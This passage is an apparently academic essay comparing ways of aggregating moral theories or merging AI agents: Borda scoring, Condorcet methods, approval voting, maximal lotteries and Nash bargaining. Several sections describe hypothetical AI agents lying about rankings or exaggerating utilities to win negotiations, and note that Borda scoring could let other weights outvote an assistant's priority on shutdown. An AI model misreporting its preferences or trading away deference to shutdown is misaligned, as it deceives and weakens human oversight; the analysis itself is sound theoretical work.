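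The reply is weaker than it looks. Risk neutrality in MEC means that a possible gain offsets an equally likely loss of the same size. A ranking doesn't show how large gains and losses are, so Cancellation has to assume that a rise from last place to second is worth the same as a rise from second to first. As a result, if the paperclip and thumbtack agents are equally strong, the Borda rule is indifferent between sharing the universe and giving all of it to either side, which is odd for two agents trying to avoid a war.

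### Splitting one option into two

The rule's best-known defect appears in a variant of the trolley problem that the philosopher Graham Oddie put to MacAskill and colleagues. A runaway train is heading for five workers. Sophie can do nothing (A), flick a switch that diverts the train towards one worker (B), or push a large man onto the track to stop it (C). She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which ranks B above C above A. She has 30% credence in a simple Kantianism, which ranks A first and B and C equal, and 30% in a sophisticated Kantianism, which ranks A above B above C.

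Under the Borda rule, she should flick the switch. But if the switch can go left or right with the same result, counting these as two options changes the answer.

| | Do nothing | Flick the switch | Push the man |
|---|---|---|---|
| One way to flick the switch | 40 | 50 | −90 |
| Two ways to flick the switch | 60 | 50 each | −160 |

The head-to-head margins explain the change. Doing nothing beats flicking the switch by 60 to 40, and Borda scoring counts that 20-point margin twice when flicking the switch is split into two options. Those two options tie with each other, so neither gains a margin to offset the loss. Sophie's moral views and the possible outcomes for the people on the track are the same as before.

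To repair the rule, MacAskill and colleagues adopt Owen Cotton-Barratt's suggestion of adding a *measure*, which assigns each option a size, with all the sizes summing to 1. MacAskill explains in the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty* that "drinking tea tomorrow" takes up more of the space of possibilities than "drinking tea with my left hand tomorrow at 3pm". An option's Borda score becomes the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If each of Sophie's three original options has size 1/3, flicking the switch scores 16⅔, doing nothing 13⅓ and pushing the man −30. Splitting the switch option in two, with each half given size 1/6, leaves all the scores the same. The measure also lets the rule handle infinitely many options, because sizes such as 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum.

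The repair works only if there is a basis for assigning the sizes. If Sophie had started with the four-option list and given each option a size of 1/4, doing nothing would have won by 15 to 12.5. If doing nothing and pushing the man have equal sizes, flicking the switch loses once its size exceeds 3/7. Sophie therefore has to know what share of the possibilities consists of flicking a switch, and her three moral theories don't determine that share.

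The philosopher Christian Tarsney raises this as one of two objections to the Borda rule in *Vive la Différence?*. Tarsney argues that it looks extremely difficult to define a measure over options that is principled and general without leading to wildly implausible practical conclusions.

Tarsney also objects that the rule treats ordinal theories as if they had hidden cardinal values. Suppose a theory ranks x above y, with twenty other options in between. If the theory had hidden cardinal values, the twenty options would be some evidence that x is much better than y, so it would make sense for them to affect the scores. But if the theory is only ordinal, there is no difference in value to estimate, and the theory gives no reason to prefer evenly spaced values to any others.

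Borda scoring in effect assigns 10, 5 and 0 points to the first, second and third choices of every agent that strictly ranks three options, including the paperclip agent. This fills in the missing middle value. It also sets an exchange rate between agents, because every strict ranking gets the same range. Both conventions are useful, but an agent has no reason to regard the result as a compromise based on its actual values.

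### Comparing options without points

The Borda rule doesn't need points, which partly answers Tarsney. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, uses only majority margins, the differences between the votes on each side of a pairwise comparison. One option *ordinally dominates* another if it has a larger margin against every option on the list. Among scoring rules, only Borda never chooses a dominated option. Nehring then extends the definition to dominance by lotteries over options, and proves that an option is undominated in this sense exactly when, for some set of weights on the options, it has the highest weighted average margin against them. The Borda rule is the special case with equal weights. Nehring (2023), in *Impartial Ordinalism*, lists moral uncertainty among the applications, on the grounds that moral theories may be "intrinsically ordinal".

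On this reading, assuming equal steps means assuming equal weights, which Nehring considers a serious mistake. Any Pareto-efficient option can become the Borda winner if we add enough suitably chosen *Pareto-dominated* options, meaning options that are worse for every party than one already on the list. Sometimes adding one is enough. Suppose a party with 60% of the weight prefers X to Y, and a party with 40% prefers Y to X, so X wins. Now we add Z, which both parties consider worse than Y. From best to worst, the first party ranks the options X, Y, Z, and the second ranks them Y, Z, X.

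| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Z joins the list | 20 | −20 | – |
| After Z joins the list | 40 | 80 | −120 |

Y now wins because it beats Z by 100 to 0, while X beats Z by only 60 to 40. Both parties prefer Y to Z, and it is hard to see why Z should affect the choice between X and Y. A measure helps only if it gives Z almost no size. An agent that can propose options could also add ones like Z on purpose.

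Nehring addresses this problem by changing the weights. Pareto-dominated options can have a weight of zero, and near-identical options can share a single weight. Nehring specifically proposes the Plurality-weighted or "Pluri-Borda" rule, which weights each comparison option by the share of voters who rank it first. In the example above, Z then has no weight and X wins again. The rule also still selects the retrial in Julia's case, with a score of about 22 against −2 for acquittal and −20 for conviction. Nehring calls it a good rule for most problems but does not claim it is ideal.

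This rule has a severe limitation when merging two agents. If their favourites differ, it puts all the weight on those two options, and the stronger agent's favourite always wins. The paperclip agent would get everything with a weight of 0.51. The ordinary Borda rule sometimes chooses a compromise between two parties, though it may do so because of irrelevant options. For ordinal theories, Tarsney has proposed replacing Borda scores with the uncovered set, a rule based on pairwise majorities.

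### Which options belong on the list

Some of these problems depend on whether the list contains only the options available in the decision at hand (the *narrow* version of the rule) or every conceivable option (the *broad* version). MacAskill and colleagues use these names, following Amartya Sen.

The narrow version can pick a different winner when a losing option is removed. Jason is hiring for a sales job. Applicant A is a single mother with no other job prospects, B is the best qualified, and C comes from a poor background but has other job prospects. Jason has 30% credence in a theory that ranks A above B above C, 30% in one that ranks B above C above A, and 40% in one that ranks C above A above B. Each theory gives an applicant one point for every applicant ranked below them, multiplied by Jason's percentage credence in the theory. C scores 110, A scores 100 and B scores 90, so Jason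 should hire C. If A withdraws, B beats C by 60 to 40 and Jason should hire B.

This violates Contraction Consistency, the condition that removing losing options should not change the winners. A broad version avoids the problem because the conceivable options and their scores are the same in every decision. But nobody could calculate the scores. To score hiring C, Jason would need to know how much of the space of all possible actions each theory ranks below it.

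MacAskill and colleagues tentatively choose the narrow version and argue that its inconsistency is tolerable. They doubt that money pumps pose a real threat to people whose choices vary in this way. Gustafsson's *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* argues that the Borda rule can still recommend a sequence of choices that is worse according to every theory. The other common reason for wanting Contraction Consistency is to prevent tactical voting. In Jason's case, a voter with the first theory's ranking could avoid the worst outcome on that ranking, C, by pretending to rank B first, which would make B win. MacAskill and colleagues dismiss this worry because moral theories cannot lie about their rankings, but this defence does not apply to a merger of agents, who can lie about theirs.

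The list also matters when an agent ranks only part of it. An agent might be able to name its favourite of five plans but not to order the other four. Treating the four as tied gives the favourite a score of 4 and the others −1 each, but it also implies that the agent judged the four equal, when it made no such judgement. According to Terzopoulou and Endriss's *The Borda Class*, the literature contains several rival ways of extending the rule to such rankings, usually designed for a particular use.

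### When some parties know more than their ranking

If one agent has only a ranking and another has a cardinal utility function, applying the Borda rule to both would waste the second agent's cardinal information. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with two equally likely theories whose values are cardinal but not comparable between the theories.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
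| Theory 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 90 | 100 |

The Borda rule declares a three-way tie, although B is nine-tenths of the way from the worst option to the best under both theories.

For cases like this MacAskill and colleagues propose *variance voting*, which rescales each theory's values before adding them:

u*(x) = (u(x) − μ) / σ.

Here μ is the mean of the theory's values over the options and σ is their standard deviation, both calculated using the measure. Each theory's values then have a variance of 1, and the person chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted sum. In the example, B gets 0.59 and the others get −0.30 each. The aim is to give equally likely theories equal influence. An earlier proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart equalised the range between each theory's best and worst options, which gives too much influence to theories that place nearly every option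 at one extreme or the other. Applied across all possible decisions, it could make a single lie as bad under an absolutist theory as condemning 10 billion people to lives of agony is under a bounded form of utilitarianism. A person with 1% credence in the absolutist theory would then have to tell a murderer the truth about where their family is. MacAskill and colleagues measure a theory's influence by how far its values lie from complete indifference between the options. This distance is proportional to σ, so theories with the same σ have the same influence.

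To combine ordinal and cardinal theories, MacAskill and colleagues very tentatively suggest a single-step procedure. It uses Borda scores as the values of each ordinal theory, rescales all the theories to the same variance, and adds up the results, weighted by credence in each theory. If some cardinal theories are comparable with one another, the procedure rescales them as a group, because rescaling them separately would destroy their common scale.

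Suppose the paperclip agent has only a ranking, while the thumbtack agent assigns 0 to all paperclips, 9 to half and half, and 10 to all thumbtacks. Counting the three options as equally large gives these scores.

| | Weight | All paperclips | Half and half | All thumbtacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip agent, from its ranking | 0.6 | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |
| Thumbtack agent, from its utilities | 0.4 | −1.41 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
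| Weighted sum | | 0.17 | 0.24 | −0.41 |

Half and half wins. If the thumbtack agent had also supplied only a ranking, all paperclips would have won, so information from one party can be enough to make a compromise possible. But only the thumbtack agent's score for half and half reflects how much that agent values it. The paperclip agent's score of 0 comes from the Borda convention, and would be the same if that agent considered half and half barely better than all thumbtacks. The thumbtack agent also has a reason to exaggerate. If its true value for half and half were 5, reporting that would leave it with nothing, while reporting 8 would be just enough to win it half the universe.

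Tarsney classifies this procedure as *structural enrichment*, which adds structure to the simpler theories until they match the richer ones. One objection is that the rescaling creates a new sensitivity to irrelevant options. Suppose there are a million options, and only the same hundred are worth considering under each of ten ordinal theories. Nine of the theories rank the remaining 999,900 in a strict order, and the tenth ranks them all equally. These ties make the tenth theory's Borda scores much less spread out, so the rescaling gives extra weight to its ranking of the good options.

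Tarsney overstates the effect in saying that the tenth theory's favourite is then certain to win, even if the theory has only 1% of the credence. If all the options are equally large, each step in the tenth theory's ranking of the good options counts about 58 times as much as a step in one of the others. At 1% credence, that gives each step a little over half the weight of a step on which the other nine theories agree, so they could still outvote it if they all favoured the same rival. Even so, a theory should not gain this much influence by failing to distinguish between options that nobody would choose.

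Enrichment is also hard to extend beyond simple rankings and ordinary utilities. Some theories include infinite values, and others have several dimensions of value with no trade-offs between them. An assistant with layered utilities has a ranking, but Borda scoring would turn the absolute priority of shutdown instructions into a finite number of points, which enough weight on the other side could overcome.

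*Structural depletion*, by contrast, uses only the information that every theory provides. If every theory at least ranks the options, the person can apply a voting rule that uses only the rankings. If some theories only divide options into permissible and impermissible, My Favourite Option is almost the only rule left. Depletion avoids made-up information, but in the case of the two theories that both put B nine-tenths of the way to the top, it would discard the information that makes B attractive.

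Tarsney tentatively defends the remaining strategy, *multi-stage aggregation*, as the least bad. It first combines theories of the same kind using the rule that suits them, then combines the results using enrichment or depletion. MacAskill earlier supported such a procedure, but he and his co-authors now reject it because of cases like the following.

| | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
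| Theory 1 (ordinal) | 4/9 | Best | Second | Worst |
| Theory 2 (cardinal) | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Theory 3 (cardinal, comparable with Theory 2) | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

The first stage averages Theories 2 and 3, which gives A 8, B 10 and C 12. This combined ranking puts C first, and in the second stage it defeats Theory 1 because it has 5/9 of the credence. If the person gives up Theory 2 altogether, Theory 1 has 4/7 of the credence and Theory 3 has 3/7, so A wins. Theory 2 ranks A first, yet A wins only when the person gives up Theory 2, which violates Updating Consistency. The first stage causes the problem by turning a near-tie between Theories 2 and 3 into a vote for C with their full combined credence. Among agents the effect would be worse, because the second agent could get A by leaving the negotiations. The single-step procedure chooses A with or without Theory 2.

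However, Tarsney found that the single-step procedure can fail in the same way when the person is also unsure about the facts. In one example, a single cardinal theory, incomparable with Theory 1, replaces Theories 2 and 3. It values A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0 in one state of the world and at 0, 10 and 20 in the other. Their expected values are again 8, 10 and 12, and rescaling the variance of these values enlarges the small differences enough for C to win. If the person then rules out the first state, in which A is best, A wins.

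MacAskill and colleagues' favoured response is to keep the values for the two states separate and take a single expectation over moral theories and states of the world together. They acknowledge as a drawback that this evaluates risky options by their expected value under every theory, even theories that reject expected utility, such as one that ranks options by their worst possible outcome. They defend this by treating decisions under uncertainty as a matter of rationality, which moral theories don't settle. But an agent with its own attitude to risk could decline to merge on those terms.

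## Other voting rules: pairwise majorities, approval and lotteries

Under the Borda rule, options that nobody would choose can decide the winner. In an extreme example from Nehring, one party has 99% of the weight and another has 1%, but a hundred such options make the smaller party's favourite win. Pairwise majority voting compares the two favourites directly, so these options have no effect and the larger party's favourite wins by 99 to 1.

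The Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and rival, held that a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes, should always win. A rule that selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one is called a *Condorcet extension*. MacAskill and colleagues compare this approach with Borda's using a tennis tournament in which everyone plays everyone. One player wins every match, each time in a final-set tiebreak, while another loses to that player by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. The unbeaten player wins the title under a Condorcet extension, but the other player wins under the Borda rule, which adds up points. MacAskill and colleagues do not find it obvious which approach suits moral uncertainty.

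### Cycles and the smallest worst defeat

Julia's trial has a Condorcet winner, the retrial, but Jason's hiring decision has none. He has 30% credence in a virtue theory that ranks the applicants A, B, C, 30% in a non-consequentialist theory that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in a consequentialist theory that ranks them C, A, B.

A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. This is a Condorcet cycle. It arises even though each theory's ranking is consistent, because a different pair of theories makes up the majority in each vote.

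A Condorcet extension therefore needs a way to choose when there is no Condorcet winner. The Simpson–Kramer method picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. A and B each have a defeat by 40 points, while C's only defeat is by 20, so Jason should hire C. MacAskill and colleagues find this intuitively right, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and the ranking with the most credence should prevail.

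Because the Simpson–Kramer method counts only each option's worst defeat, it can also select an option that loses to every other option by majority vote. In another of Nehring's examples, a, b and c form a cycle in which each loses once by a third of the votes. A fourth option, d, loses to all three, but by less than a third each time, so the method selects d.

MacAskill and colleagues reject the method for a different reason. In their example, a military commander, Jane, has to take aid to a town through enemy territory. She can bomb a hospital to distract the enemy (A), bomb an ammunition factory (B), go through with her soldiers moderately armed (C), or arm them much more heavily (D). She divides her credence between five theories. New arguments then lead her to raise her credence in the fifth, keeping the ratios between the other four the same.

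| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| Partialist consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
| Mild non-consequentialism | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

The worst defeats change accordingly.

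| | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6/16, to D | 6/16, to A | 8/16, to B | 4/16, to C | D |
| After | 10/20, to D | 2/20, to A and D | 4/20, to B | 8/20, to C | B |

Extra credence in thoroughgoing non-consequentialism changes the choice from D to B, even though that theory ranks D above B. The theory also ranks C above D, so the extra credence increases the margin by which C defeats D. The switch to B violates Updating Consistency, the main condition in MacAskill and colleagues' argument for Borda. They report that two more sophisticated Condorcet extensions, the Schulze method and ranked pairs, make the same choices as Simpson–Kramer before and after the change in credence.

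In an election, the corresponding fault is the *no-show paradox*, in which voters get a better result by staying at home. Moulin's theorem applies to every Condorcet extension, so no way of resolving cycles can remove this fault. When agents merge, one with the fifth ranking would do better if the others underestimated its power.

### The uncovered set

Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, nevertheless defends a Condorcet method, the McKelvey uncovered set. When no pairwise vote is a tie, option x *covers* option y if x beats y and also beats everything that y beats. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers. Equivalently, an option is uncovered if it beats every other option either directly or in two steps, by beating a third option that beats the other one (Electowiki, *Uncovered set*). With Jane's original credences, this test gives these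 results.

| Option | Beats directly | Beats only in two steps | Uncovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | D | Yes |
| B | C, D | A | Yes |
| C | D | A | No, because it never reaches B |
| D | A | B, C | Yes |

B covers C, since B beats both C and the only option C beats. Jane may choose any of the other three.

Tarsney's case for the uncovered set begins with the two objections to Borda, that it treats ordinal theories as if they had hidden cardinal values and that it needs a measure over options. The uncovered set depends only on which option wins each pairwise vote. In Sophie's trolley case, doing nothing beats both flicking the switch and pushing the man by 60 to 40, so it is the only uncovered option, however many ways there are to flick the switch. Borda gave the opposite verdict before the switch option was split.

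Tarsney also argues that the uncovered set mostly avoids the force of MacAskill's objection to Condorcet methods. Jane's case supports this. After she changes her credences, D beats B, and A now covers B. C is no longer covered, because it beats D, which now beats B. The uncovered set changes from A, B and D to A, C and D, replacing thoroughgoing non-consequentialism's third choice with its first.

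The rule achieves this partly by sometimes leaving more than one option. In Jason's cycle, all three applicants are uncovered, so he learns nothing about whom to hire. He could use a second method to pick one option from the uncovered set. But a Condorcet winner covers every other option, so the combined procedure would always select a Condorcet winner if there was one. That would make it a Condorcet extension that picks a single winner, and Moulin's theorem would apply. Agents that have to build one successor face the same difficulty, because they cannot stop at a shortlist.

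### Approval voting for incomparable options

Pairwise votes and Borda scores both have problems when a theory doesn't rank two options against each other. Tarsney describes theories with several dimensions of value, on which one option is at least as good as another only if it is at least as good on every dimension. For example, art and wilderness might be incomparable on some theory. If a donation could fund a museum, a slightly better museum or a wetland reserve, that theory would rank the better museum above the ordinary one, but the reserve would be incomparable with both.

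Borda scoring gives the better museum 1, the reserve 0 and the ordinary museum −1. These scores place the reserve between the two museums, although the theory doesn't rank it against either. Treating incomparable options as equally good also fails, because if the reserve were exactly as good as each museum, the museums would be as good as each other.

Approval voting needs no comparison between the reserve and the museums. Each theory approves every option it permits, and the option whose approving theories have the most total credence wins. Here the theory would approve the better museum and the reserve, since no available option is better than either. Tarsney finds it plausible that sorting options into permissible and impermissible is the one task every moral theory has to perform. If so, approval voting can include every theory, and it is simpler than extending Borda to incomplete rankings.

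But if theories approve only what they permit, approval voting is the same rule as My Favourite Option and shares its main weakness. In Julia's case, conviction would win with 35% approval, ahead of the retrial with 34%. If each theory instead approved its top two options, the retrial would win with 100%. A ranking doesn't show which options are acceptable, so each theory or agent would have to supply that separately. This is less information than a utility function requires, and an agent that cannot order its options may still be able to say which ones it would accept.

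### Rules that choose a lottery

None of these rules avoids both the problem of split options and problems caused by changes in the electorate. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, prove a general result of this kind, using two conditions:

- Population-consistency: if two separate groups would both choose some outcome, the combined group should be willing to choose it too.
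- Cloning-consistency: adding variants of one option, which every voter ranks next to it, should not affect the chances of the other options.

Borda meets the condition on combining groups, called population-consistency, and ranked pairs meets the condition on clones. Brandl and Brandt show that, under mild background assumptions, only a rule that uses lotteries can satisfy both. They also report an older theorem by Young and Levenglick that no Condorcet extension without lotteries satisfies population-consistency. This conflict already appears with three options and nine voters.

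*Random dictatorship* satisfies both conditions. It draws one party at random by weight and adopts that party's first choice. This is proportional chances voting without the negotiations of a moral parliament. Jason would hire A with probability 30%, B with 30% and C with 40%. The rule also gives the parties no reason to lie, which matters more once they are agents. However, it ignores everything below each party's first choice. Julia would convict an innocent person with probability 35%, although two of her three theories, with 65% of her credence, rank conviction last.

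*Maximal lotteries*, which Peter Fishburn proposed in 1984, use the pairwise votes as well. Let M(x, y) be x's majority margin over y, which is negative if y wins. A lottery that gives each option x a probability p(x) is maximal if, for every option y,

Σ p(x) · M(x, y) ≥ 0, summing over all options x.

No option has a positive average majority margin against a maximal lottery. Such a lottery is also the best way to randomise in a game where two players each secretly name an option, and the player whose option loses the pairwise vote pays the other the margin. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and linear programming can find one efficiently.

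In a cycle of three options, the maximal lottery gives each option a probability proportional to the margin between the other two. Jason's margins are 40 for A over B, 20 for B over C and 40 for C over A, so the lottery gives A 20%, B 40% and C 40%. Its average margin against A is zero, because B loses to A by 40 points, C beats A by 40, and B and C are equally likely. Its average margins against B and C are also zero. Random dictatorship's lottery is not maximal, because it loses to C by 6 points on average (0.3 × −40 + 0.3 × 20).

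When a Condorcet winner exists, the maximal lottery picks it with probability 100%. Moulin's theorem still does not apply to maximal lotteries, because it concerns rules that pick a winner outright. Jane's maximal lotteries are as follows.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/7 | 3/7 | 0 | 3/7 |
| After | 0 | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |

Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism ranks the options C, D, B, A. The chance of its first choice rises from zero to 1/7, the chance of one of its top two choices stays at 3/7, and the chance of its last choice falls from 1/7 to zero. The new lottery is therefore better for this theory under every set of utilities that fits its ranking.

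A weaker guarantee holds in every case. When a theory gains weight, an option drawn from the new lottery is at least as likely to be better, on that theory's ranking, than one drawn from the old lottery as it is to be worse. By the definition of a maximal lottery, the new lottery cannot beat the old one on average under the old credences, and the old one cannot beat the new one under the new credences. The two sets of credences differ only in the weight added to that theory, so its ranking cannot favour the old lottery on average.

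Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, show that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies both population-consistency and *composition-consistency*. Composition-consistency, a stronger form of cloning-consistency, requires the variants of an option to divide that option's probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options. Random dictatorship fails this condition because voters whose first choice is not one of the variants have no say in how the probability is divided among them. The original proof represents the electorate by the proportion of voters with each preference ranking, and Brandl and Brandt extend it to finite numbers of voters. Both versions assume an unlimited supply of possible options. If the supply is limited to any fixed number of four or more, other rules also satisfy both conditions.

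Maximal lotteries also never give any probability to a Pareto-dominated option, such as the hundred in Nehring's example, and they randomise much less often than random dictatorship. In simulations that Brandl and colleagues report, with 15 voters and preferences of a kind common in political science, a Condorcet winner existed in 98% of cases with three options and 59% with 50. Those figures may not carry over to moral theories or AI agents, which may disagree in other patterns.

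Maximal lotteries don't require individual rankings to be complete or transitive, so they can include parties whose own preferences form a cycle, such as the language models that Chawla, Thompson and Young tested. Random dictatorship can't, because such a party may have no first choice.

Nehring describes maximal lotteries as a hedge against uncertainty about how to weight the options in the comparison. A maximal lottery maximises the average margin under the least favourable set of weights. Nehring asks whether such thorough agnosticism should be the final position, and why a lottery should be better than the options in it.

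Another drawback is sensitivity to the parties' weights. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), which applies the rule to comparisons between AI models, shows that a small change in the mix of people whose preferences count can change the lottery sharply. It proposes the lottery with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible mixes. In Jason's case, if consequentialism has 49% of his credence and the other two theories have 25.5% each, the maximal lottery gives A 2%, B 49% and C 49%. If consequentialism has 51%, C wins outright. Agents that have to estimate their relative power would find it hard to agree on whether a party's weight was just above or just below half.

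### When there are only two parties

With two parties, the jump occurs at equal weights and is as large as possible. Suppose the paperclip agent has a weight of 60 and the thumbtack agent 40. The paperclip agent wins the vote on every pair of options they disagree about, so the majority ranking is the paperclip agent's ranking. If that ranking is transitive, there is no cycle, and its first choice is the Condorcet winner. Simpson–Kramer, ranked pairs, the uncovered set and maximal lotteries all select turning the whole universe into paperclips. The thumbtack agent affects the result only between options that the paperclip agent ranks equally.

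When the two agents have equal weight, every disagreement between them is a tie. They rank all paperclips, half and half, and all thumbtacks in opposite orders, so every margin is zero and every lottery over the three options is maximal. The rule then permits an even split, but it also permits giving everything to either side. A third party can prevent this, provided no party has more than half the weight.

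Brandl and colleagues prove that population-consistency and composition-consistency together require majority rule between two options. An agent with 40% of the power that wants 40% of the influence must therefore reject at least one of these conditions. Random dictatorship violates composition-consistency but still satisfies cloning-consistency, which seems a modest loss.

Majority rule is easier to defend when one person is weighing two theories than when separate agents are merging. If Alice has 60% credence that one option is better and knows nothing about how much is at stake on either theory, choosing that option is reasonable. Nehring considers the majority comparison arguably compelling when there are two options, for much the same reason. But the thumbtack agent is a real agent, not a hypothesis that is probably false. If it has a 40% chance of winning a war, it has no reason to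 accept an agreement that gives it nothing.

To leave the thumbtack agent some influence, a rule has to use the weights as probabilities or as multipliers for scores. Random dictatorship gives it a 40% chance of getting the whole universe, the same chance as in the war but without the destruction. It never selects half and half, because neither agent ranks that first. The Borda rule can select a compromise, but only if the list contains enough suitably placed options. Under approval voting, half and half wins with 100 points if each agent approves only its favourite and half and half. But the paperclip agent can secure its favourite by approving nothing else, so a compromise can win only if the paperclip agent approves it too.

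The parties could also divide resources instead of gambling. Brandl and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a lottery can be read as shares of something divisible, such as time or money. A paper published by the Happier Lives Institute considers this approach to moral uncertainty. In its example, J plans to donate most of her lifetime earnings and has 60% credence in a theory that strongly favours global health charities. Majority rule would send the whole donation to those charities. Under the paper's proposal, J would instead split it among all the theories in which she has credence and spend each share as that theory recommends.

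If shares were proportional to power, the paperclip agent would get 60% of the universe for certain and the thumbtack agent 40%. Alexander considered this treaty less attractive than a merger. Proportional shares also work only for things the agents can divide, and they can't divide a choice such as whether their successor will accept shutdown.

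## Nash bargaining between moral theories

Dividing resources in proportion to credence or power misses arrangements that every party would prefer. Bargaining theory is about how to choose among such arrangements. In a bargaining problem, all the players can do better with an agreement than without one, but they disagree about which agreement is best. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) treat moral theories as the players. They replace the delegates' negotiations in Bostrom's parliament with a formula and leave out the voting.

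### The model

The formula needs four inputs:

- Credences: p_i is the person's credence in theory i.
- Utilities: u_i(a) is the choiceworthiness of option a according to theory i, on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale.
- A feasible set: this contains the available options and every lottery over them.
- A disagreement point: d_i is the utility theory i gets if the theories reach no agreement.

An option is a candidate only if no theory ranks it below the disagreement point. The *asymmetric Nash bargaining solution* is the candidate that maximises

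N(a) = (u_1(a) − d_1)^p_1 × (u_2(a) − d_2)^p_2 × … × (u_n(a) − d_n)^p_n.

Each bracket contains one theory's gain from agreement. The credences are exponents, so more credence in a theory moves the solution towards that theory's favourite option. Splitting a theory with credence 0.6 into two identical copies with credence 0.3 each does not change the solution, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6.

The mathematician John Nash proposed the original version, without exponents, in 1950. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that Nash showed only this solution satisfies:

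- Scale invariance: rescaling a player's utilities does not change the solution.
- Pareto optimality: no feasible option Pareto-dominates the solution.
- Symmetry: players with the same utility function and the same disagreement utility get the same utility.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing an option that was not the solution does not change the solution.

Scale invariance holds because replacing u_i with k·u_i + c, where k is positive, multiplies N(a) by the same factor for every option. The disagreement utility changes in the same way, so c cancels out and theory i's gain is k times as large. The factor is therefore k^p_i, and the options stay in the same order.

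For the paperclip and thumbtack agents, a weighted sum produced three different winners from three sets of numbers for the same two rankings. Suppose they bargain instead, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and each gets 0 if they fail to agree. If the paperclip agent values half and half at 8 out of 10 and the thumbtack agent values it at 5, the Nash solution is half and half. Multiplying all the thumbtack agent's numbers by ten no longer changes the solution. But lowering the paperclip agent's middle value from 8 to 3 changes it to a lottery with a 60% chance of all paperclips and a 40% chance of all thumbtacks. The Nash solution therefore needs cardinal utilities, but they don't have to be comparable between agents.

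Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore assume that every theory satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory. They find this "a little awkward", since a person may have some credence in a theory with cyclic preferences, or in one that ranks gambles by their worst outcomes. They "do not know how to adapt bargaining theory" to avoid this assumption, and note that MEC has the same limitation.

### A compromise that neither theory ranks first

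One of their examples has two theories and three options.

| | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Theory 2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

If the disagreement point gives each theory its worst outcome, 0, then B beats every other option and every lottery when the credence p in Theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. At equal credences, N is 0.7 for B and 0.5 for a coin toss between A and C. When p exceeds 0.7, the solution is a lottery between A and B in which A has probability (p − 0.7)/0.3. At p = 0.85, A and B are equally likely.

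If we put both theories on the same scale from 0 to 1, as in the table, MEC gives A a score of p, B 0.7 and C 1 − p. It therefore chooses B over exactly the same range of credences as the Nash solution, so the choice of B is not by itself a reason to prefer bargaining to MEC. The two methods differ outside that range, where MEC switches to A or C outright. The Nash solution does not select Newberry and Ord's compromise worth 5 to both theories, because a coin toss between the theories' top-ranked options gives each theory 5.5.

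### Choosing a disagreement point

In a real negotiation, the disagreement point is what would happen if the talks failed. There is no obvious equivalent for moral theories in one person's head, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as something to choose according to how sensible the resulting decisions are. They consider three options: giving each theory its worst available outcome, giving each theory what it would expect from random dictatorship, or using an outside default such as doing nothing.

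The choice makes a large difference. Take the three options above with 80% credence in Theory 1, and suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to Theory 1 and 0.6 to Theory 2.

| Disagreement point | Its value to Theories 1 and 2 | Nash solution | Expected utility of the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcomes | 0 and 0 | A 33%, B 67% | 0.80 and 0.47 |
| Random dictatorship | 0.8 and 0.2 | A 64%, B 36% | 0.89 and 0.25 |
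| Doing nothing | 0 and 0.6 | B for certain | 0.70 and 0.70 |

A theory has a stronger bargaining position if it loses little when there is no agreement. If the default is to do nothing, Theory 2 gets the compromise for certain despite having only 20% of the credence. Making random dictatorship the default helps Theory 1, because any agreement must then give it more than its expected value of 0.8 under that default.

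The disagreement point also affects how well the method resists fanaticism. Scale invariance prevents a theory from gaining influence merely by assigning enormous stakes to everything, an advantage over some versions of MEC. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with very low credence can still determine the outcome if disagreement would be far worse for the other theory. Suppose a person has 99% credence in a theory that values option X at 1 and option Y at 0, and 1% in a theory that values them the other way round. If disagreement is worth 0 to both theories, the solution gives Y a 1% chance. If disagreement is instead worth −100 to the first theory and 0 to the second, the solution is Y for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say it is unclear whether real cases meet this condition and whether fanaticism is always a mistake.

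### Options that should not matter

Nash's fourth condition protects the solution from the kind of irrelevant option that can decide a Borda count only if adding the option doesn't move the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss the case of Abdullah, who awards philanthropic grants and divides his credence between a version of utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

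| Grant application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

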